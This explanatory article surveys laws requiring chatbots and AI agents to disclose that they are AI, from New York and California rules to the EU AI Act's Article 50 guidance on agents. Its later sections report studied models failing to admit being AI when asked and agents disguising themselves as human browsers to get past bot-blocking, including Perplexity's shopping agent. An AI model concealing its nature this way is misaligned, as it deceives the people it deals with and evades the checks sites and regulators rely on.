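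The article applies to generative AI with a language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes nearly every general chatbot as well as companion apps. It exempts systems for customer service and for research or technical help, but only if they can't respond on other topics. If a fifteen-year-old asked a general chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln for a history lesson, the roleplay would probably be illegal, even though she knows she is talking to an AI.

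The Business Council, a New York business group, objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the bill would cover educational tools that minors use every day. The Lincoln example suggests the objection still has merit. A ban that applied only when a user sincerely asks what the chatbot is would prevent deception while restricting much less, but it wouldn't prevent attachment, which seems to have worried New York's legislators more.

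### Age checks

To treat minors differently, an operator has to know which users are minors, so rules for minors can affect every user. The Business Council complained that S9051's requirement to verify ages contradicted the bill's own standard of "actual knowledge". The enacted bill has the same tension. It defines a protected minor as a user the operator actually knows is under 18, but it lets an operator offer the listed features only if the user isn't such a minor and the operator has used an approved method to establish this. An operator that never checks ages therefore can't offer the features to anyone.

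An adult in New York may have to prove her age before a chatbot can give her a personal opinion. She can't just state it, because operators may rely on a user's own statement only when she says she is a minor. To limit the loss of privacy, the law requires operators to offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and to delete the information after the check.

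California's Adam's Law also lets operators treat every user as a child. This avoids collecting proof of age, but adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the operator actually knew they were adults. Colorado and Georgia require only commercially reasonable methods to estimate age, and Georgia requires them only in proportion to the risk that minors will reach sexual content. A notice shown to everyone avoids these problems.

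### Free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raised the main constitutional objection in response to AB 410. It argued that requiring disclosure from all bots, not only deceptive ones, serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. In its view, the prewritten answers in a simple chatbot are a person's speech delivered through a program, and people also write the code of more sophisticated chatbots.

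The Assembly committee responded that generative AI has only a loose connection to human speech, because nobody chooses its particular words. It drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as technology separates an output from a human choice. The committee also argued that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, which burden speech less than most alternatives. Under the bill, a bot could discuss anything as long as people knew it was a bot.

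The second answer is better because AB 410 placed its duty on the person who uses the bot, who has free speech rights whatever the status of the bot's output. The committee conceded that someone might shape a bot so closely to their own message that the bill would affect their rights. Someone who runs a political satire account, for example, might want readers to judge the jokes before learning how they were made. Requiring a short factual label is a modest burden, but it is still compelled speech.

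The committee's second answer is a weak defense of New York's Article 48, because the ban on personal opinions and flattery restricts what the chatbot may generate. A court might accept that restriction to protect children, but a state defending the ban can't describe it as only a label, and the age checks place part of the burden on adults.

### Federal bills and pre-emption

US federal law imposes no general duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. The closest rule covers phone calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so callers usually need consent in advance. The GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, would have required chatbots to disclose that they are AI at the start of each conversation and every thirty minutes, and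 would have barred AI companions for minors.

Federal law can also pre-empt, or override, state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a legislative proposal to pre-empt many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The order excluded child safety laws from the legislative proposal, which suggests that protections for minors are politically safer than rules for adult customers, such as Maine's or AB 1609.

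States have continued to pursue chatbot laws despite the threat. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, and the California and New York laws of that autumn came at least nine months after Trump's order.

### China and South Korea

China required labels on some chatbots before most American states did. Its "deep synthesis" provisions, in force since January 2023, require a conspicuous label on services that simulate a person in conversation if they might otherwise confuse the public.

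Further Chinese rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 required providers to tell users prominently that they were interacting with an AI. It also required a reminder, by pop-up or similar means, at first use, at a new login, and when a user showed signs of excessive dependence. Providers had to prompt users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

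A reminder triggered by dependence fits Bores' reasoning better than New York's timed reminder, because it targets people who are becoming attached. But to send it, the provider must monitor how attached each user is. Operators following New York's rule need only a timer, so they learn less about their users.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 31 requires a business that offers a product or service based on generative or "high-impact" AI to tell users in advance that it uses such AI, whether or not anyone would otherwise be misled. The act also requires labels on generative AI's output. A business that fails to give the advance notice can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), although the government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

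None of these rules clearly helps the hotel clerk who receives an email from a customer's AI agent. American companion laws protect the chatbot's user, AB 1609 protects a large company's customers, and the Korean notice goes to people who use the service. Legislators in both countries have mostly assumed that the company would be the one using the AI.

### Who enforces the duties

There seems to be little public enforcement of these duties so far, and no prominent case has come from the 2018 law. This is partly because most of the laws are new or not yet in force. In addition, people who mistake an AI for a person often don't find out, so they have no reason to complain.

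New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, operators can face penalties of up to $15,000 a day under Article 47. California's SB 243 lets users sue, but they must show that the violation caused them an injury in fact, which is difficult if the only violation was a missing reminder.

AB 1609 allows no private suits. Its first penalty is $5,000, at most 0.001% of the revenue of any company it covers. The law doesn't define a violation. If each conversation counted as a separate one, the penalties would matter much more, since a thousand conversations could cost a company nearly $10 million.

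### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute about an agent that didn't identify itself concerns disclosure to a website rather than to a person. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can shop for its user. Browsers normally send websites a short text, the user-agent string, that identifies the visiting software. According to National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website*, Perplexity decided not to use a string that would have shown Amazon that the agent was active and let Amazon block it.

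Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in its store, and sued in November 2025 under federal and Californian laws against unauthorized computer access. Perplexity answered that Amazon wanted to keep out agents because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Both companies have a commercial interest in whether agents identify themselves, because a store can easily refuse an agent that does.

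In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but stays kept it from taking effect, as Ballard Spahr (2026) explains. On 4 August the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated it. The court reasoned in three steps:

1. The federal law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorization, and the agent is "a tool, not a person" for that purpose.
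2. The browser on the user's own computer communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions.
3. So, on the evidence so far, the user accessed Amazon, and Perplexity didn't.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for shopping with an assistant. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court left the ruling in place. The case continues in the lower court.

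The court ruled only on who accesses a website under anti-hacking laws, so its decision doesn't give agents a right to conceal what they are. The answer on access could change with a different design, such as an agent that runs on Perplexity's servers and contacts Amazon directly. The court also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service, which could require agents to identify themselves. But Amazon's customers are the ones who agree to those terms. If Perplexity's agent didn't identify itself, the customer might be the one who had broken the contract, perhaps without knowing about the omission.

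## The European Union's disclosure rule and how it applies to agents

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the European Union's AI Act has required companies that supply interactive AI systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. The rule covers anyone the system interacts with, even if they have never used the product or heard of the company behind it. It therefore protects the hotel clerk, whom the American and Asian laws mostly leave out.

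The rule applies to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" (ai-act-law.eu, *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*). A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. People don't have to be told they are dealing with an AI if that is already obvious. AI that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI undercover agent, is also exempt, unless the public can use the system to report crimes.

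### Who has to act

The provider must ensure that people are informed "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are", in the European Commission's words. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people in the EU use the system's output, and so do providers who give their system away as open-source software. The rule doesn't cover a model on its own, but the Commission encourages model developers to build disclosure in. Gausen and colleagues wanted developers to do this through training.

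If the hotel buys an agent to answer complaints, the software company that sells it is the provider and has to make sure guests know it is an AI. If the hotel develops the agent itself, the hotel is the provider. If it modifies a purchased system and runs it under its own name, it becomes the provider of the new system.

Ana has no duty under Article 50(1), because she isn't the provider and isn't acting professionally. But the exemption for personal use covers only users like her, so her agent's provider still has to comply. Ana might tell the agent to sign as "Ana" and not mention that it is an AI. The guidelines don't discuss whether users may do this. A provider that offered a setting for hiding the disclosure would have trouble arguing that it had designed the agent to inform people.

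### From the proposal to the guidelines

The original proposal covered AI systems "intended to interact with natural persons", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). The word "directly" came later and appears in the provisional agreement, reproduced in Algolia's *Article 52*. The rule was still numbered Article 52 in that text.

The Act never mentions AI agents, as the law firm William Fry points out, so the specific guidance on them comes from the Commission. It published draft guidelines on 8 May 2026 and the final text on 20 July, thirteen days before the rule took effect. The final version includes more on agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026).

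The guidelines still didn't formally apply in August. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) explains that they would apply only after formal adoption, which had to wait for the translations. The translations were online by 5 November, on a page that describes the guidelines as adopted. So companies had to follow the rule for about three months before the guidance formally applied. The delay made little legal difference because the guidelines aren't binding even now.

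### The four conditions

The European Commission breaks the rule's scope into four conditions, all of which must be true:

1. The system is an AI system. An out-of-office reply or a set of fixed, rule-based answers isn't one.
2. It is intended to interact. Both sides must be able to contribute, and the system must respond to what it receives. One exchange is enough, either side can start it, and email counts. A spam filter doesn't interact in this sense.
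3. The interaction is direct. It isn't direct if a human employee uses AI to help write replies, or if someone else passes on what the AI produced.
4. The other party is a natural person. An exchange between two machines doesn't count if its output isn't meant to reach anyone.

Ana's agent meets all four conditions when it emails the clerk. If the agent drafts the email and Ana presses send, it is less clear whether the interaction is direct. The Commission says the duty to disclose still applies when a human might step in or review the output. When a conversation mixes human and AI replies, the AI replies must be disclosed unless they were "properly reviewed and sent by humans" who are the main participants in the conversation.

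Two lawyers at the firm Stibbe, writing in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, compare this with the data protection rule on automated decisions, under which human involvement must also be meaningful. In their view, someone who just copies and pastes the AI's suggestion is not meaningfully involved. They add that the comparison is imperfect because the data protection rule concerns who determines a decision, while Article 50(1) concerns who a person is communicating with.

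By this standard, a three-second glance at the draft probably isn't a proper review, so the clerk should still learn that an AI wrote the email. But the provider can't tell how carefully Ana read it. A cautious provider could put the disclosure in every draft and let Ana delete it after reviewing the text.

### When an AI is obvious enough

A provider who wants to rely on the exception for obvious cases has to be able to show that it applies. The European Commission's test has three steps:

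1. Identify the audience. This includes people the system isn't aimed at but is reasonably likely to reach.
2. Imagine an average member of that audience who is reasonably well-informed, observant and careful. If the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities, the provider has to expect less of this person.
3. Ask whether this person would recognise the AI in that setting. The voice, the writing style, the profile picture and any visible mechanical parts all matter.

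The exception applies only if there is "almost no doubt left". It isn't enough that people generally know chatbots exist, because they may still not recognise one when they meet it.

The Commission accepts that a coding assistant available only to professional developers needs no notice. These users know what such tools do and don't expect a person to be typing the suggestions. But many coding tools let anyone sign up, including a fourteen-year-old learning to program. The exception also wouldn't apply if a coding agent emailed a question to the volunteers who maintain a piece of software, because they can't see the tool it came from.

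A public helpdesk chatbot needs a notice because anyone might use it, and the Commission says that users may take its replies for human ones. Even if 98% of visitors recognised it as AI unaided, as in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment, a helpdesk with a million visitors a year would have 20,000 who did not.

Article 50(1) is about whether people know they are interacting with an AI system, so it can apply to a robotic cat even though nobody takes one for a person. The Commission requires a notice for a companion pet that closely resembles the real animal and behaves like one. An owner who charges it every night knows it is a machine but may not know it uses AI, and a care home resident with dementia may think it is a real cat. A robot that looks more like a machine could be exempt. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator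 AKOS, gives the example of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts.

### Notices that don't suffice

Article 50(5) requires a clear and distinguishable notice no later than the person's first interaction with the system. Providers can choose the form, but the European Commission lists several notices that aren't enough by themselves. The reasons in the table are partly the Commission's and partly inferred.

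| Notice | Why it isn't enough |
|---|---|
| A line in the terms and conditions or the documentation | People often don't read it |
| A watermark or hidden data in the file | People can't perceive it |
| "Hello, I'm your assistant" | An assistant could be a human |
| "Services on this website use AI" | It doesn't identify which replies come from an AI |
| "This system uses LLMs" | It names a technology (large language models) without explaining what that means for the user |
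| A tone at the start of a phone call | Callers may not know what it means |

AKOS adds "I am a digital assistant" to the list. "I am an AI assistant writing for Ana" would pass, but an email signed "Ana's assistant" would not.

Besides giving the notice, providers must add the separate machine-readable marking that Article 50(2) requires, which doesn't have to be visible to the clerk. Providers whose generative systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking.

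One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough. The Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier situations, including AI companions, health and financial advice, and complaints handling. So the hotel's complaints agent would probably have to remind Ana during a long exchange. The Commission doesn't set an interval like New York's three hours, and it warns that people stop paying attention to notices they see too often.

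The system must also disclose that it is an AI when someone asks or seems confused about it. This goes further than Utah's law, which requires most businesses to disclose only when clearly asked. It may also be the hardest part of the rule to comply with. A provider can put a banner at the top of the screen, but the models in the *RealityTest* study often failed to disclose that they were AI even when asked directly.

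### The refund under the guidance on agents

The European Commission applies the rule to agents that can interact with the people who instruct them or with anyone else while carrying out a task. Its examples include agents that make bookings, manage correspondence and negotiate contracts. The table shows how this would apply to Ana's refund.

| What happens | Who is on the other side | Disclosure the guidance calls for |
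|---|---|---|
| Ana opens the product and sets the goal | Ana | That it is an AI |
| The agent searches her mailbox | Software | None |
| It asks her to approve the email | Ana, at authorisation | That it is an AI, again |
| It emails the front desk | The clerk | That it is an AI and is acting for Ana |
| The clerk's manager takes over and writes back | A second person | The same, in the agent's first message to the manager |
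| It tells Ana that the hotel has offered €60 | Ana, at reporting | That it is an AI, again |
| She confirms the settlement | Ana, at validation | That it is an AI, again |

The manager is in the table because the Commission counts the first interaction separately for each person. The simplest way to comply is to put the line in every email.

#### Naming the principal

Agents must disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting". The Commission's reason is that people need to know who has delegated authority and who is accountable for the agent's actions. This disclosure helps the clerk, who has to find the booking and know who will be bound by a settlement.

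A name alone is weak evidence of whom an agent represents, because a fraudster could have an agent write in Ana's name and ask the hotel to pay the €120 to a different card. The Commission therefore wants agents to disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible. For example, the EU's digital identity wallets could hold electronic proof of who an agent is and what it is allowed to do.

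Naming the principal can also reduce people's privacy. Someone who phones a clinic to ask whether it treats a certain illness doesn't have to give her name, but under the guidance, her agent should name her if it makes the enquiry. The Commission makes no exception for such cases. It is unclear whether saying "on behalf of a private customer" would be enough.

#### Disclosing wherever a person is likely

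If a provider can't reliably tell in advance whether its agent will interact directly with people, as with a general email agent, the Commission wants the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever such interaction is "reasonably likely". This includes interaction with people who act for a company, so the clerk is covered even though Ana's complaint is against the hotel.

An email to a front desk is likely to reach a person, even if some hotels answer automatically. So is a live chat on the hotel's website, where an employee may take over. A query to a database of room prices is unlikely to reach anyone.

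The agent should be "designed at the architecture level, and instructed," to disclose that it is an AI. An instruction alone may fail, as Gausen and colleagues found. Having ordinary software add the disclosure to each outgoing message would be more reliable, because the model could not omit it.

#### Telling Ana again

Ana already knows she is using an AI agent, but reminders at authorisation, reporting and validation may still be useful because the Commission includes moments when the agent relies on the output of another AI system. If the agent reports that "the hotel" offered €60, Ana may think a manager has considered her complaint and that this is the most she can expect. If she knew the offer came from the hotel's own agent, she might ask for a person to look at it.

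The wording requires Ana's agent to disclose that it is an AI at such moments, but only implies that she should learn about the other AI. It also doesn't require the agent to show its plan or reasons. An "AI agent" label beside the approve button would probably comply, but it would help her much less in spotting a bad settlement than a screen that quotes her original instructions.

#### A chain of agents

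Suppose Ana's agent writes to the hotel's agent, which passes a summary to the clerk. This exchange ends with a person, and the guidance extends to agents that work with "other AI agents that directly interact with the natural persons". Two agents can exchange messages without notice if nobody is meant to see the result.

The hotel's agent may not need to give the clerk a notice, because he is a trained employee using an internal tool, and the Commission treats it as obvious in such cases that the person is dealing with an AI. So he knows that an AI wrote the summary, but not that an AI also wrote the complaint. Ana's agent may have disclosed itself in its message, but if the hotel's agent shortens this to "Guest wants €120, no hot water", the disclosure is lost.

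The provider of Ana's agent can put the disclosure in every message but can't make another company's agent pass it on. The provider of the hotel's agent could design it to keep such disclosures, but the guidelines don't clearly require this. They tell each provider to consider the whole chain but don't settle who is responsible when the disclosure is lost partway along it.

### "Intended" and "capable"

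The main criticism of this guidance is that it goes beyond the Act. Article 50(1) covers systems *intended* to interact directly with people, while the Commission's guidance covers agents *capable* of doing so. Stibbe lawyers writing for Lexgo say that this exceeds the literal text, and that the guidance on chains extends the duty to indirect interaction. William Fry similarly argued that the draft moved the threshold from certain to plausible interaction.

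The difference matters less than it seems for an agent like Ana's. A company that sells an agent to manage people's correspondence clearly intends it to write to other people, even if the company can't name them. The Commission can also argue that the rule exists to prevent deception, and that the clerk is equally deceived whether or not the provider foresaw the email.

The criticism is stronger for an agent built for something other than contacting people. If a coding agent unexpectedly emails a stranger to ask for a password, its provider could say that it never intended the agent to contact anyone. The Commission would reply that such contact was reasonably likely once the agent had access to email. That may be a sensible rule, but it is hard to derive from the word "intended". A company facing a fine can fairly expect the law to state what it had to do.

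The guidance on chains has a similar problem. Legislators added the word "directly" to the original proposal, which suggests they wanted to exclude some interactions.

The duty to name the principal has the weakest basis. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. It doesn't require telling them whom the agent acts for, though that may be just as useful to the clerk. An authority that wanted to fine a provider for leaving out Ana's name would have to justify the fine from the Act itself, because the guidelines are not legally binding.

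### What agents did before the rule applied

In the 2025 AI Agent Index, published seven months before the rule took effect, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for 21 of their 30 agents, which gives some idea of how much providers had to change. Only four of the companies they asked for corrections gave substantive comments.

The business platforms leave disclosure to their customers, but Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible whoever the customer is. A platform could argue that a customer who builds an agent with its tools and puts it into service under its own name is the provider. That argument may be right for a heavily customised agent, but it is less convincing if the customer only switched on a ready-made one.

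Staufer and colleagues also found that seven of the thirty agents published stable technical identifiers that websites can check. Six used identifiers resembling those of the Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. The company Browser Use advertised that its agent could get past bot-blocking systems and browse "like a human".

This doesn't by itself violate Article 50(1), because a request to a web server isn't an interaction with a person. Perplexity's decision not to identify its shopping agent to Amazon would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason. But if one of these agents typed a question into a store's live chat and an employee answered, the agent's provider would have to ensure the employee was told they were dealing with an AI.

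### Complaints and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which also check product safety, do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both the system and the underlying model, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The AI Office would therefore supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, while a national authority would supervise a start-up that had built Ana's agent on another company's model.

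The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so it exceeds €15 million only for companies with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €4 million would face at most €120,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was intentional.

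Providers can point to an approved code of practice to show that they comply with the rules on marking content, but no such code covers the notice. They have to choose their own measures for the notice, taking the guidelines into account, and a provider won't know for certain whether its notice is good enough until an authority or a court considers it.

Anyone with grounds to think a provider has broken the rule can complain to an authority. The clerk wouldn't have to show harm, but as with the American laws, he may never learn that an AI wrote to him. Authorities can also investigate without a complaint. An inspector could sign up for an agent and have it email a colleague to check quickly whether it discloses that it is an AI and whom it acts for.
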